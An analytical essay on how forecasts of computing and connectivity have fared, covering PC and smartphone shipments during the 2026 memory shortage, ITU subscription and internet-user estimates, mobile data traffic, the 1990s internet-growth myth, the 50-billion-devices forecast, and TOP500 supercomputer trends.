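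Gartner extended the 12% growth rate and concluded that the installed base would pass 2 billion by early 2014. A rough estimate from the 2008 base and that year's replacements, allowing for growth of 12% a year, puts the lifetime of a PC at just under five years. Simply dividing the base by replacements gives about six years, which is too long because the machines being retired dated from years when sales were lower. Even five years of sales at the 2011 level would have supported only about 1.8 billion PCs. To reach 2 billion, people would have had to keep their PCs for more than five and a half years. They may have done so, since longer lifetimes were one reason sales fell. In that case, the same change that made the shipment forecast too high would have helped the base reach 2 billion.

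The total computing capacity of these machines can keep growing even if their number does not. Suppose that $N$ machines are in use, each lasts $L$ years, and each year's new model is a fraction $g$ faster than the last. If this year's model has performance $p$, total capacity is

$$C = \frac{N}{L}\left(p + \frac{p}{1+g} + \dots + \frac{p}{(1+g)^{L-1}}\right)$$

Both $p$ and $C$ rise by the fraction $g$ every year, although $N$ stays the same. For example, if new machines improve by 20% a year and the number of PCs in use stays at one billion, their total capacity grows by 20% a year.

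Longer lifetimes reduce capacity less than they reduce sales. In the same example, a move from four-year to five-year lifetimes makes the average machine older and leaves total capacity about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. This delays growth by about five months, after which capacity again grows by 20% a year. Shipments, however, stay 20% lower for as long as people keep their machines for five years. For forecasting capacity, how fast new machines improve therefore matters more than how many are sold in a given year. A forecast for PCs and phones would still cover only part of the world's computing capacity.

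### Sales during the memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centres were buying in large quantities, raised the price of PCs and phones. IDC revised its forecasts several times. By late 2025 it had changed its forecast for smartphone shipments in 2026 from 1.2% growth to a 0.9% fall, according to The New Indian Express' *Component shortage, product delays to dent smartphone industry growth in 2026*. In December 2025 it published two pessimistic scenarios for the PC and phone markets, in which sales fell by up to a high single-digit percentage. Two months later, IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) described the outlook as worse than in either scenario.

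The later forecasts come from IDC (2026) for February and May, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) for August, and Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) for December.

| IDC forecast made in | Expected change in smartphone shipments in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | −0.9% |
| February 2026 | −12.9% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% |

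The December figure corresponds to 1.09 billion phones, about 155 million fewer than IDC had expected a year before. The forecast for 2027 changed even more. In May IDC expected shipments to fall a further 1.1% that year, but by December it expected them to fall 12.6%, to 953 million phones.

Smartphone sales held up better at first than they did later. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments fell 22% to 255.3 million, the steepest year-on-year fall in any quarter so far, according to IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026). The research firm Counterpoint put the fall at 20%, according to The Indian Express's *Global smartphone shipments record worst third quarter in 14 years*.

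For PCs, the shortage initially increased shipments. IDC counted 65.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 3%. Gartner (2026) reported 4% growth but called it "artificially inflated", because manufacturers and shops were stocking up before prices rose. Shipment figures record deliveries to shops and distributors, so they can rise while customers buy less.

*PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) reported that PC shipments fell 4.9% in the second quarter, after nine quarters of growth. IDC later revised the fall to 3.8%. Shops already had large stocks in the third quarter, and shipments fell 20.1% to 62.7 million (IDC, *PC Market Woes Continue*, 2026). Over the first three quarters together, shipments fell about 8% by IDC's figures, which is a better guide to demand than either the early growth or the later sharp drop.

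The firms expect the PC slump to continue but disagree about its size. IDC forecasts a 13.9% fall for all of 2026 and another 11.2% fall in 2027, while Omdia forecasts a 7% fall in 2027. Neither forecast is very reliable, given the revisions of the past year.

Cheap phones account for all of the expected fall in smartphone shipments. Mediasat reports that IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Sales of more expensive phones would rise slightly, partly because price increases push some models above $200. The average price would reach $682, and total revenue would grow by 1.9% in 2027 even though shipments would fall sharply that year.

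Counterpoint's analysts say people are keeping their phones longer than expected. The average phone lifetime has to rise by a third, for example from three years to four, to keep the number of phones in use constant while annual shipments fall from 1.27 billion to 953 million. That is a large change in two years, and some people, especially buyers of the cheapest phones, may end up without one.

The shortage could also slow the growth of capacity per machine. Ubrani and Reith (2026) expect manufacturers to consider lower specifications to control costs, so a new PC or phone may improve less on the one it replaces, or not at all. With fewer replacements as well, the total computing capacity of PCs and phones in use would grow more slowly, while more of the world's memory chips go into data centres, which counts of PCs and phones exclude.

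## Mobile connections and internet users: growth that slows as markets fill

The numbers of mobile subscriptions and internet users are totals at a given time, so they change more smoothly than annual phone sales. Both grew very quickly in the 2000s. Growth has slowed since then, and mobile subscriptions have almost stopped growing. The main figures come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies.

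In 2000 the world had roughly 740 million mobile subscriptions, about 12 for every 100 people. By 2025 it had 9.2 billion, or 112 per 100, according to ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions*. Subscriptions grew by almost 11% a year on average, but little of the growth is recent. ITU's *The number of mobile broadband subscriptions is approaching the level of mobile-cellular* (2024) puts growth over the previous five years at 1.1% a year. The number per 100 people was 112 in both 2024 and 2025, so subscriptions grew only as fast as the population.

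Mobile broadband subscriptions, which include internet access, are still growing by about 5% a year and reached 99 per 100 people in 2025. Much of this growth comes from customers switching from voice-only plans. Mobile broadband made up less than half of all mobile subscriptions in 2015 and 89% in 2025, so this source of growth will soon run out.

The same thing is happening with 5G, the newest generation of mobile network. The network equipment maker Ericsson (2026) counted 162 million new 5G subscriptions in the first quarter of 2026. Subscriptions to the three older generations fell by 118 million that quarter, so total subscriptions grew by about 44 million, or 0.5%. Kurzweil's successive technologies kept total computing growing, but customers for each new generation of mobile network now mostly come from the one before, so the number of subscriptions barely grows.

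Internet use has more room to grow. Roughly 400 million people were online in 2000, less than 7% of the world's population. ITU (2026) estimates 6.3 billion for 2026, or 76%, which is about 3% more people than the 6.1 billion online in 2025.

### Revisions larger than a year's growth

ITU revises its estimates for past years as new data arrive. It first estimated that 5.5 billion people used the internet in 2024. A year later, ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) raised that figure to 5.8 billion. The revision added about 300 million people, more than the roughly 240 million who came online during 2025. ITU has since raised its 2025 figure as well, from 6.0 to 6.1 billion.

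The number of internet users grew by 3 or 4% in both 2025 and 2026, comparing each year's ITU figure with the revised figure for the year before. The figures as ITU first published them, 5.5, 6.0 and 6.3 billion for 2024 to 2026, show growth dropping sharply from 9% to 5%, but only because they come from different editions.

The breakdowns are even less comparable. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the share of city dwellers who use the internet fell from 85% to 82%, while internet use in low-income countries rose from 23% to 32% of people. New survey data, or changes in which countries ITU classes as low-income, probably explain most of both changes. Internet use is unlikely to have fallen that much in cities, or grown by two-fifths in the poorest countries, in a year.

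Two accounts of the same edition disagree about whether growth is slowing. Zavazava (2025), who heads ITU's development bureau, wrote that progress in getting people online was slowing. Odendaal (2026), in *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains*, reported a slight acceleration, from 2.9% in 2024 to 3.3% in 2025. Zavazava is right about the long run, since growth used to be far higher. The one-year rise of 0.4 percentage points is weak evidence of acceleration, because a single revision can change the total by 5%.

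### Subscriptions and people

There are more mobile subscriptions than people, yet many people have no phone. ITU explains that many people hold several subscriptions and that some subscriptions belong to connected devices. Someone may have one SIM card (the chip that identifies a subscription to the network) for work and another for private calls, and a car or an electricity meter may have its own.

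A count of unique subscribers includes each person once, however many SIM cards they have. This count is harder to make because an operator can count its own SIM cards but can't tell whether the same person also uses a rival network, so someone has to ask people, usually in a survey. ITU's figures on phone ownership also count people. In 2026, 84% of those aged 10 and over owned a mobile phone. If about five-sixths of the world's 8.3 billion people are in that age group, roughly 5.8 billion of them own a phone and 1.1 billion do not. The average owner would then have about 1.6 subscriptions.

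High-income countries have 142 subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, and more than 95% of people aged 10 and over own a phone. Low-income countries have 70 subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, but only 57% of people in that age group own one. Treating 70 subscriptions per 100 inhabitants as 70% phone ownership would underestimate how many new customers are left.

The total also varies by source. Ericsson puts mobile subscriptions at 8.8 billion at the end of 2025, 4% below ITU's figure. That gap equals almost four years of growth at the recent rate.

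### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

The standard S-curve, the logistic curve, has the formula

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of subscriptions per 100 people, $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the logarithmic growth rate at the very start, and $t_0$ is the date at which $N$ reaches half the ceiling. Differentiating gives the growth rate at any later point:

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = r\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

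Suppose a market has 5 subscriptions per 100 people. Subscriptions are growing at 0.90$r$ if the ceiling is 50 and at 0.97$r$ if it is 150. These rates are too close to tell apart in noisy data.

The analyst's position is worse than this, because $r$ is also unknown and has to be estimated from the same data. A slightly higher $r$ can make up for a lower ceiling. The table below compares three curves with the same current level, 5 subscriptions per 100 people, and the same current logarithmic growth rate, 0.36, or 43% a year.

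| Ceiling (per 100 people) | Three years earlier | Now | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.62 | 5 | 43 |
| 150 | 1.67 | 5 | 88 |
| None (exponential) | 1.70 | 5 | 183 |

The figures for three years earlier differ by at most 5%, about as much as ITU revised its 2024 user count, yet the forecasts differ by a factor of four. Waiting for more data helps, but slowly. With a ceiling of 50, the growth rate takes another five and a half years to fall to half of $r$, and the market is half full by then.

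A forecaster can also estimate the ceiling from something other than the data. One phone per person would have been a natural guess in 2000, and globally it was only about 11% too low. For some regions it was much worse. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, has 159 subscriptions per 100 people, compared with 92 in Africa. World Report Now's *Mobile subscriptions by country*, which republishes World Bank data, lists figures from 20 in Micronesia to 365 in Hong Kong, as well as a scarcely believable 574 for Fiji. The global guess was close partly because people with two subscriptions made up for people with none.

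The same guess would have failed badly for fixed telephones, which peaked at 19 lines per 100 people in 2006. A household usually shares one line, so the number of households matters more than the number of people. Fixed lines have declined since then, recently by about 3% a year. A logistic curve levels off at its ceiling and stays there, so even one with the correct peak would have missed this decline.

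Internet users are an easier case because their number cannot exceed the population. If the number of users kept growing at the latest rate of about 3.3% a year, it would match today's world population in less than nine years. The share of people online was 74% in 2025 and 76% in 2026, and a logistic curve through those two points with a ceiling of 100% reaches only about 90% by 2036. The true ceiling is probably a little lower than 100%, since 93% of people in high-income countries are online.

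Even with a known ceiling, the date is uncertain because ITU rounds its percentages. The reported rise from 74% to 76% could be anything from one percentage point to three, so the same curve could reach 90% as early as 2032 or as late as 2046. A longer series would narrow that range if all of it came from one edition.

### Mobile data traffic

Mobile data use has grown much faster than the number of subscriptions. In *Continued strong growth of mobile network data traffic in Q2 2026*, Ericsson estimates that monthly traffic on the world's mobile networks rose from just over 30 exabytes (EB) in the second quarter of 2019 to 220 EB in the second quarter of 2026. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes. Traffic grew about sevenfold over the period, or about 33% a year, while the number of subscriptions hardly changed.

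Traffic growth has slowed too. *Mobile data traffic* (2025), a page by the Swiss telecoms regulator ComCom, uses Ericsson's series to show annual growth falling from nearly 100% in 2018 to between 20 and 25% in 2024. Of the later figures below, those for the third quarter of 2025 come from IEEE ComSoc's *Highlights of Ericsson’s Mobility Report* (2025), those for the first half of 2026 from Ericsson's own publications, and those for the third quarter of 2026 from Ericsson (2026), the announcement of the report's November edition.

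| Period | Growth on a year earlier | Monthly traffic (EB) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | nearly 100% | |
| 2024 | 20–25% | about 164 (end of year) |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 20% | |
| First quarter of 2026 | 22% | 210 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 23% | 220 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 22% | 229 |

If traffic had kept doubling every year from its 2019 level, it would have reached about 3,800 EB a month by mid-2026, 17 times the actual figure.

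Slowing growth is weak evidence that traffic is nearing a ceiling, because the data don't fit a logistic curve. Annual growth has fallen from nearly 100% to 22%. As logarithmic rates, that is a fall from 0.69 to 0.20, or about 70%. On a logistic curve, this would mean traffic had passed 70% of its ceiling. The amount added each year would then be shrinking, because it peaks at the halfway point. But Ericsson reports that traffic increased by more in 2025 than in any earlier year. In the year to mid-2026 networks added about 41 EB a month, more than all the traffic they carried in mid-2019. The percentage rate has also edged up since early 2025, which can't happen on a logistic curve.

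With subscriptions almost flat, most of the growth in mobile traffic has to come from people using more data. Video makes up about 75% of that traffic. The average smartphone used 22 gigabytes a month at the end of 2025, but regional averages ranged from 5 in sub-Saharan Africa to 37 in the region that includes India, with Western Europe at 25. Income alone doesn't determine how much data people use, and data use has no benchmark like one phone per person to suggest where growth might stop.

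Some of the growth in mobile traffic comes from fixed wireless access, a home internet connection that runs over the mobile network. It accounted for 28% of the traffic at the end of 2025. When a household chooses it over cable, the television it streams counts as mobile data. Ericsson expects fixed wireless traffic to more than triple by 2031, while other mobile traffic grows 2.2-fold. Excluding fixed wireless traffic gives a better measure of how much people use their phones.

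Ericsson also expects traffic growth to slow, and in June 2026 it forecast a rate of 14% a year by 2031. Its November forecast is 582 EB a month in 2032, 2.4 times the 2026 level, which implies average growth of about 16% a year. Constant growth of 22% a year would give about 800 EB a month. Traffic grew somewhat faster than Ericsson expected in both 2025 and early 2026, so the true figure may well lie between the two.

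The November edition also contains a new series that is still in its earliest stage of growth. On one operator's network, consumer generative AI services rose from 0.06% to 0.31% of all mobile data traffic in 18 months. At that pace, their share would pass 100% in less than six years. Ericsson's researchers warn against assuming the same growth at other operators. Even for this operator, the data can't show where the share will level off, because at 0.31%, a ceiling of 5% would have slowed growth by only about 6%, and a ceiling of 50% by less than 1%.

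## Internet traffic and connected devices: two forecasts and what happened

Mobile data traffic nearly doubled in 2018, but twenty years earlier many people believed that the whole internet was growing far faster. In the late 1990s companies, journalists and government officials repeated the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. At that rate, traffic grows in one year by a factor of

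$$2^{365/100} \approx 12.6$$

and in four years by a factor of about 25,000. Traffic was in fact doubling about once a year, which gives a factor of 16 over four years.

The second forecast, made in 2010 and 2011, was that the world would have 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Forecasters lowered that number before 2020. The forecast assumed a modest growth rate, and its error came mostly from what the forecasters counted.

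### A surge that lasted two years

Traffic did double about every 100 days in 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1994 the internet's US backbone, the long-distance links at its core, carried about 15 terabytes (TB) a month. Two years later it carried about 1,500 TB a month, a hundredfold increase, which is equivalent to doubling every 110 days.

The surge came just as reliable measurement stopped. Until 1995, the National Science Foundation funded the internet's backbone and published data on its traffic. Commercial providers then took over and kept their figures private. According to CAIDA, a research group that studies internet data, there were no real traffic data after that.

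In *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) of AT&T Labs estimated from what evidence they could find that traffic was growing about 100% a year. The table below shows their later year-end estimates for US backbones next to the traffic each growth rate would have produced from the 1996 level.

| December | Estimated traffic (TB a month) | Doubling every year | Doubling every 100 days |
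|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 6,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 12,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 24,000 | 37 million |

The estimates are rough because most providers released no data. But the popular claim was too high by a factor of at least five after one year, and by a factor of at least a thousand by 2000.

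Public information was enough to cast doubt on the claim that Internet traffic had doubled every three months since 1994. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that at this rate, even with 500 million users, each would have had to account for 1.5 megabits per second of backbone traffic around the clock by the end of 2000. Most people had modems that could send at most 28 kilobits per second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

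### How the claim spread

The claim got official backing in April 1998, when a US Department of Commerce report, *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues), said that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days. A few pages later, the report attributed the estimate to UUNET, a large backbone provider owned by the telecoms company WorldCom. The report's endnotes cite a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, which sold systems for storing copies of web pages closer to users. The Associated Press then reported the figure as the government's.

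Other numbers in the report should have raised doubts. The number of internet users grew about 2.5-fold during 1997. If traffic had grown 12.6-fold, the average user would have moved about five times as much data as a year earlier, mostly through the same slow modems.

The claim's meaning had also changed by then. Inktomi attributed the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, but according to Odlyzko (2010), O'Dell was mostly talking about capacity in those years, and only about UUNET's network. Jessica Yu, a former UUNET employee, told Odlyzko that she had heard O'Dell speak of traffic but understood him to mean only UUNET's traffic (Odlyzko, 2010). In a message quoted by Coluccio (2010), Odlyzko describes an email of O'Dell's from the end of 2000, in which traffic doubles each year while capacity grows eightfold.

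Capacity is a poor measure of traffic because it can grow much faster. Between May 1996 and February 2001, capacity on the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States grew about 100-fold (165% a year), while traffic grew about 20-fold (88% a year). When the network's operators tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, traffic growth sped up only briefly.

In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a mailing list for network engineers what they had believed during the boom. *off-topic*, his summary of the replies, reports that people who had joined the industry late, especially at small companies, tended to take the claim seriously. Some had seen growth like that themselves, including one whose own business's traffic grew a thousandfold in two years. Engineers at the large networks knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but they said nothing in public. Some didn't want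 to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, and the claim was also useful when they wanted money for new equipment.

At the end of 2000, staff in AT&T's own internet division believed that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, and they were telling customers so. Researchers at the same company had published the correct rate, about a doubling each year, two years before. AT&T's traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling annually while its managers thought it was shrinking. Odlyzko was surprised that many of them seemed disappointed when he told them this.

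### The part it played in the fibre glut

The belief mattered because networks take years to build. Suppose a company builds ten times the capacity it needs today. If traffic doubles every 100 days, the network fills in 11 months, but if traffic doubles every year, filling it takes more than three years. A company that expected the faster rate could therefore think it was building cautiously and still leave most of its fibre idle if traffic only doubled every year.

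In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre in the United States could not meet demand. According to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet*, the telecom crash came when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded demand. Odlyzko put the waste at $150 billion in America and $50 billion elsewhere, according to an Economist article quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003).

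The false growth rate probably did not cause all this by itself. Investors were also overpaying for internet companies that owned no fibre. Real traffic was doubling every year, which was unprecedented for a communications network and would have justified a lot of building. The industry had run short of capacity in 1997, when equipment makers couldn't keep up, and the rush to catch up that year and the next made the false rate look more credible. Some idle capacity was also useful, since people buy fast connections for quick responses, not to keep them full. Odlyzko's statement that the myth had "helped inflate" the bubble in optical networking stocks seems about right.

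### Fifty billion connected devices

At an industry fair in February 2010, Hans Vestberg, then the head of Ericsson, predicted that there would be 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Converge Digest's *Ericsson's Vestberg* (2010) reported that the figure included connections between machines. In March, Fortune's *Ericsson CEO devices not phones are the future of wireless* (2010) quoted him calling it a "vision". By May, others in the industry were repeating the number but giving the date as 2025 or 2030, according to 3G4G's *50 Billion Connected Devices by 2020 (2025?)* (2010). A year after the announcement, Ericsson said that the world might exceed 50 billion by 2020, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson Raises Target* (2011).

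Ericsson explained the number in a white paper, *More than 50 Billion Connected Devices*. It expected 3 billion people in 2020 to have enough money to pay for being online all day, and those in rich markets to own 5 to 10 connected devices each. It also expected 1.5 billion vehicles and 3 billion electricity, water and gas meters. If all 3 billion people owned as many devices as those in rich markets, and every vehicle and meter had a connection, the total would be

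$$3 \times (5 \text{ to } 10) + 1.5 + 3 = 19.5 \text{ to } 34.5 \text{ billion}$$

This leaves at least 15 billion devices unexplained. The only other figure the white paper gives is 100 billion processors shipped by 2020, which is a cumulative total rather than the number in use. For the forecast to hold, half of them would have had to be still working and online.

Cisco, which makes network equipment, published the same forecast using a different method. *The Internet of Things* (Evans, 2011) started from an estimate of 500 million connected devices in 2003. Evans took his growth rate from a Chinese study of internet routing data from 2001 to 2006, which found that the internet doubled in size every 5.32 years, or grew about 14% a year. Applying this rate to devices was already a large assumption, because routing data describe how networks connect to each other.

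The bigger problem is that the method doesn't produce Evans's numbers. From 500 million devices in 2003, a doubling every 5.32 years gives about 1.2 billion in 2010. Evans gave 12.5 billion, ten times as many, and attributed the increase to smartphones and tablets. Annual smartphone shipments first passed a billion in 2013, so fewer than 7 billion can have been sold in the seven years from 2004 to 2010, even before subtracting discarded phones. At least 5 billion of the 12 billion new devices, and probably far more, must have been something other than smartphones.

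From 2010 onward, the forecast roughly follows the stated growth rate, so the result depends on the starting figure, and Cisco had several. Cisco's *Top 25 Predictions*, from December 2009, put the number of connected devices at 35 billion by 2010, nearly six for every person. The next item on the list predicted that devices online would outnumber people by 2020. In June 2011, two months after Evans forecast 25 billion devices for 2015, another Cisco publication forecast 15 billion for the same year, according to The Fonecast's *Network-connected devices expected to outnumber people two-to-one within 5 years* (2011). Cisco (2012) then put the number already connected at 10 to 15 billion.

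The table below applies Evans's growth rate to each of these starting points.

| Starting figure | Devices in 2020 at a doubling every 5.32 years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion in 2003 | 4.6 billion |
| 15 billion in 2015 | 29 billion |
| 12.5 billion in 2010 | 46 billion |
| 35 billion in 2010 | 129 billion |

Forecasts based on the same company's figures and the same growth rate can thus differ by a factor of 28. IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* reported that forecasters were scaling back the 50 billion figure, and it mentions an even higher forecast of 1 trillion, made by IBM in 2012.

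### What counts as a connected device

The number of devices in 2020 is harder to establish than the amount of traffic that crossed a network, because no one operator sees them all and analysts disagree about what to include. Phones and PCs are the easiest to count. ITU's figures imply about 8.7 billion mobile subscriptions in 2020, and there were probably between 1 and 2 billion PCs in use. Adding all the vehicles and meters that Ericsson expected, as if each had its own connection, brings the total to about 15 billion. To reach 50 billion, the world would have needed another 35 billion televisions, cameras, sensors and other objects, more than four per person. The forecast therefore looks much too high for devices that connect to the internet themselves. Even in 2025, mobile subscriptions, the best-counted group, came to 9.2 billion, less than a fifth of the 50 billion.

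Some analysts use "internet of things" only for objects other than phones, tablets and computers. In Ericsson's breakdown, vehicles and meters came to 4.5 billion, and adding personal devices made the total four to eight times larger. A count that excludes phones and PCs therefore can't be compared with the forecasts by Ericsson and Cisco, which included them.

Short-range devices are harder to classify. 3G4G counted a device as connected if it had a valid internet address, which includes a laptop on home Wi-Fi but excludes wireless headphones that reach the internet only through a phone. Ericsson's white paper describes cars in which many devices connect through a gateway, and an analyst could count such a car as one device or as dozens.

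Radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags make the largest difference to the count. These are cheap labels, usually without a battery, that send a number when a scanner powers them. Evans traces the internet of things back to research on such tags at MIT, so there is some reason to include them. Shops attach them to clothes and parcels in enormous numbers, and a count of every tag ever made could pass 50 billion even if no new devices went online. But most tags stop being useful after the sale, so the number in use at any time is far below the number made.

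### Different errors from companies with the same interest

The errors in the two forecasts behave differently over time. An error in the growth rate compounds. Compared with annual doubling, doubling every 100 days overstates traffic about sixfold after one year and about 1,500-fold after four. An error in the starting figure stays the same in proportion. If Evans's 12.5 billion was twice the true number, his 2020 forecast would also have been double the true number, even if his growth rate was right.

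Both forecasts were too high, and most of the companies behind them stood to gain from high numbers. UUNET and Level 3 sold network capacity, while Ericsson and Cisco sold the equipment that more devices would need. This helps explain why they repeated the figures and why few people inside the companies objected.

Commercial interest does not fully explain the errors. The Commerce Department had nothing to sell, and AT&T's managers believed a growth rate that made their own business appear to be failing. Coffman and Odlyzko, who published the correction, also worked for AT&T. Cisco had the same interest in both of its 2011 forecasts for 2015, but the two differed by 10 billion devices. Ericsson sells network equipment, but its recent forecasts of mobile traffic have been slightly too low. It can check those forecasts against traffic measurements every quarter, which nobody could do for internet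 traffic in 1998 or for connected devices in 2010.

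## Supercomputers: the TOP500 list and the AI systems missing from it

There was no agreed way to count connected devices, but supercomputers have a standard test. Since 1993 the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest machines twice a year by speed on Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of linear equations. Speeds are given in floating-point arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). A teraflop/s is a trillion FLOP/s, a petaflop/s is a thousand teraflop/s, and an exaflop/s is a thousand petaflop/s.

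Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Owners run the test themselves and submit the result, so the list can omit some of the world's fastest machines.

Other tests would rank the machines differently. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives results for HPCG, a benchmark that depends more than Linpack on how quickly a machine can move data. LineShine, the Chinese machine that now leads the list, runs HPCG at 1% of its Linpack speed. Japan's Fugaku is a fifth as fast as LineShine on Linpack but almost three-quarters as fast on HPCG.

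### Two growth rates, before and after 2013

The usual way to track the list over time is to add up the Linpack speeds of all 500 machines. The earlier totals below come from editions of the list, and the latest comes from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

| Edition | Sum of all 500 (petaflop/s) | Average growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 0.0011 | |
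| June 2003 | 0.375 | 79% a year |
| June 2013 | 223 | 89% a year |
| June 2018 | 1,220 | 40% a year |
| June 2022 | 4,400 | 38% a year |
| November 2026 | 19,570 | 40% a year |

The combined performance of the TOP500 list doubled about every 14 months over the first twenty years and has doubled about every 25 months since 2013. If the earlier trend had continued, the November 2026 total would have been around 800 exaflop/s, 40 times the actual figure.

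The growth rate roughly halved and then held steady for 13 years, whereas on a logistic curve it would have kept falling. An analyst who took the slowdown in 2018 for the upper half of an S-curve would have forecast too little growth, and one who extended the old exponential would have forecast too much.

The end of Dennard scaling, which had kept clock speeds rising, partly explains why growth slowed in 2013, though it came almost a decade earlier. Builders could still add more processors, but that takes money and electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) points out that government projects historically shaped the list and that their budgets grew slowly. Better chips and slowly rising budgets would produce something like the steady, lower growth since 2013. Owners also started keeping their machines for longer, so I would not put much weight on any single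 cause.

### The first exaflop machine

The simplest forecast of the first exaflop machine used two earlier milestones. ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, passed one teraflop/s in 1997, and Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, passed one petaflop/s in 2008. At the same rate, the next thousandfold increase, to one exaflop/s, would have come in 2019.

The Next Platform, a trade publication, complained in November 2021 that the new list still had no exaflop machine. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 1.1 exaflop/s on the June 2022 list, three years later than forecast. In June 2019 the fastest listed machine, Summit, ran at 0.149 exaflop/s, about a seventh of what the forecast required.

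A more ambitious target was to build an exaflop machine by 2015 that ran on 20 megawatts of power. In 2008 a group led by the computer architect Peter Kogge studied what this would take for the US defence research agency, DARPA. The group correctly identified power as the hard part, and its most developed design needed more than three times the target. Frontier came very close to the power target in 2022, using about 21 megawatts, but it was seven years late.

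The 2022 date also depends on who submits results. Pilz and colleagues list China's Sunway OceanLight as the world's leading AI supercomputer in mid-2021. Press reports that year put its Linpack speed slightly above one exaflop/s, but its owner never submitted a result. If those reports were right, the forecast was two years early rather than three.

The record speed has risen more slowly since then. LineShine is twice as fast as Frontier was in 2022, so doubling it took four years.

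### How much one machine can change the trend

Between November 2025 and June 2026, the combined performance of the TOP500 systems rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s, or 25% in seven months. LineShine entered the list that June with 2.198 exaflop/s, equal to 59% of the net increase. Without it, the total would have grown by 10%. The annualized growth rates are 47% with LineShine and 18% without it.

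TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes LineShine as "previously unlisted". The machine is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen and uses only general-purpose processors, unlike the other four exaflop machines, which have accelerator chips. A machine counts towards the sum only once its owner submits a result, which can be long after it started running. The jump in June 2026 therefore shows when China reported LineShine, but only roughly when China gained the capacity.

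Five months later the sum had grown by 4.4%, to 19.57 exaflop/s. Only 27 machines were new, which TOP500 (2026) called the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". At that pace, replacing all 500 machines would take more than nine years. Over the full year the sum grew by 31%, or 16% without LineShine.

Such swings are unavoidable because the sum depends on so few machines. The ten fastest account for half of it, and none of them changed between June and November. The machine in 500th place in November, however, was 7.3% faster than the one in June. The Next Platform (2025) calculated that a single system outside the top ten, built for the US government contractor Maximus, made up 17% of the new capacity on the November 2025 list. Extrapolations of the sum should therefore use at least several years of data.

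TOP500's organisers attribute the low turnover to AI. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), they say that "growth has indeed shifted toward AI factories", meaning very large clusters of AI chips. ITPro also cites the shortage of memory and other components. The shift to AI is a plausible explanation for 2026, but it can't explain the slowdown that began in 2013, when AI data centres were still a negligible part of the market.

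### Why so many machines are missing

According to Pilz and colleagues, Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 in 2022, presumably to attract less scrutiny and avoid US sanctions. LineShine is one of a few exceptions. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that China Telecom entered a cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators in November 2026. TOP500 received no results from other large Chinese machines.

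The number of Chinese machines on the list is falling quickly. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) counts 30, and Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) gives 18 for November. Because the China Telecom system was a new entry, at least 13 Chinese machines must have left the list in five months, about half of all departures. Older machines probably dropped below the rising entry level while owners of newer ones did not report them, so the decline does not show that China was losing computing capacity.

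AI companies have different reasons for staying off the list. A Linpack run occupies a large machine and its engineers when the company could be using them to train or sell AI models. Publishing a result also shows competitors how much computing the company has. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* noted that the June 2025 list had no figures for the machines used by xAI and OpenAI. Some companies do take part. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system built with Nvidia H100 chips, ranked seventh in 2026.

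Eagle provides a rough estimate of what is missing. It reached 0.561 exaflop/s on Linpack, and its peak 8-bit speed, as given by Pilz and colleagues, is equivalent to about 14,700 H100s. In March 2025 xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100s and similar chips. At Eagle's speed per chip, it would have reached about 7.7 exaflop/s, three and a half times LineShine's result and half the sum of the November 2025 list. Colossus would probably have done somewhat worse in practice, because very large machines lose more time to communication between chips, but even at half that speed it would have led the list.

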